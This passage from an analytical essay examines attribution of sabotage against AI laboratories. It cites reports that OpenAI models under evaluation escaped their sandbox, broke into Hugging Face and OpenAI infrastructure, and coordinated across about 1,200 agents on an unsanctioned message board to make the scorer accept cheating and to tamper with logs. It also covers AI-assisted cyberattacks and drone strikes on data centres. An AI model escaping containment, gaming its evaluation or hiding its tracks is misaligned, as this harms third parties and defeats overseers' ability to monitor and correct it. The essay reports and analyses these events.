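Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory software, Fortune (2026) reports. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

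OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. Nobody had tried to damage a rival, so this was not sabotage in a contest. It still shows that relying on motive can mislead attribution, because an investigator who began by asking which competitor or government gained from harming Hugging Face would have looked in the wrong place.

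OpenAI itself attributed the intrusion to its models, but the details remained uncertain. It said that the agents got in with stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had traced the first access to a malicious dataset. Outside investigators learned more because OpenAI gave them access. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. They worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. A government accused of sabotaging a rival would be unlikely to give the victim's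 investigators such access.

The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The possible causes of a failure at an AI laboratory now include its own models, along with faulty chips, careless staff, disgruntled insiders and foreign governments. A future saboteur could try to make an attack look like the work of the laboratory's own agents.

### What investigators can trace

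In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers use software designed to test an organisation's defences, often with cheap open models. This software is fast and persistent, but noisy enough that defenders can easily detect it at present. The agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.

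Detecting these attacks doesn't necessarily help to identify the attacker. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the tool now getting the most attention. If every suspect uses the same tool, finding it on a computer doesn't show which of them is guilty. In the formula, L is 1, so the victim's belief doesn't change.

Most of these attacks are weak evidence of what a government could do to a well-guarded AI laboratory. The agency says that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them, and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. For now, the tools probably increase the number of attacks more than the number of states or groups that could secretly ruin a frontier training run.

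The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain now traces most of its nationally significant cyber incidents to hostile governments. The figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, but it suggests that a government shouldn't count on staying anonymous once the victim starts looking.

The companies that provide AI models can sometimes identify attackers too, because an attacker who uses a company's model sends instructions through that company's computers. According to Bloomberg's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a suspected Chinese state-backed group had manipulated its Claude model into attacking about 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no record with a provider, so a careful government would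 probably do that.

All this makes it hard to put a single number on the covert attacker's risk. If a state causes obvious damage to a victim with good records and only one serious rival, its risk may be closer to the comparison's 50 percent figure than to its 20 percent figure. If the damage looks like a failed experiment, or if a dozen groups could have caused it with the same software, the risk may be well below 20 percent.

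### Open attacks on data centres

The first physical attacks on data centres were open strikes. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities, and the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Kahn (2026) reported that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

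In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they called this retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction in Iran. The Guards claimed the attack openly, although Amazon's public status page did not confirm it.

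Iran's openness fits the table's row for sides already at war. The United States and Israel were already attacking Iran, so hitting a data centre added less to the expected retaliation than it would have in peacetime. Iran also wanted its enemies to connect the damage with their own strikes, and an unexplained fault would not have let them do so. But these attacks are weak evidence about rival AI projects, because Iran wasn't competing with Amazon to build superintelligence and the data centres served ordinary customers.

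The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain show how long physical damage can last. Amazon warned in March that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Six months later, it said that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). An AI project need not have stopped for six months, because a developer with copies of its model and spare chips elsewhere could move the work. A developer that kept everything on a single site might lose it for good.

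Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon has told customers to leave its data centres in the region and that the Emirates are considering underground ones. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build, and note that they would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Burying a project could therefore make covert sabotage more attractive relative to a strike. If burial cut a strike's chance of success from 80 to 30 percent in the original comparison, the covert attack would be the better choice for any v between 0.8 and about 6.8, up from the previous upper limit of 1.87.
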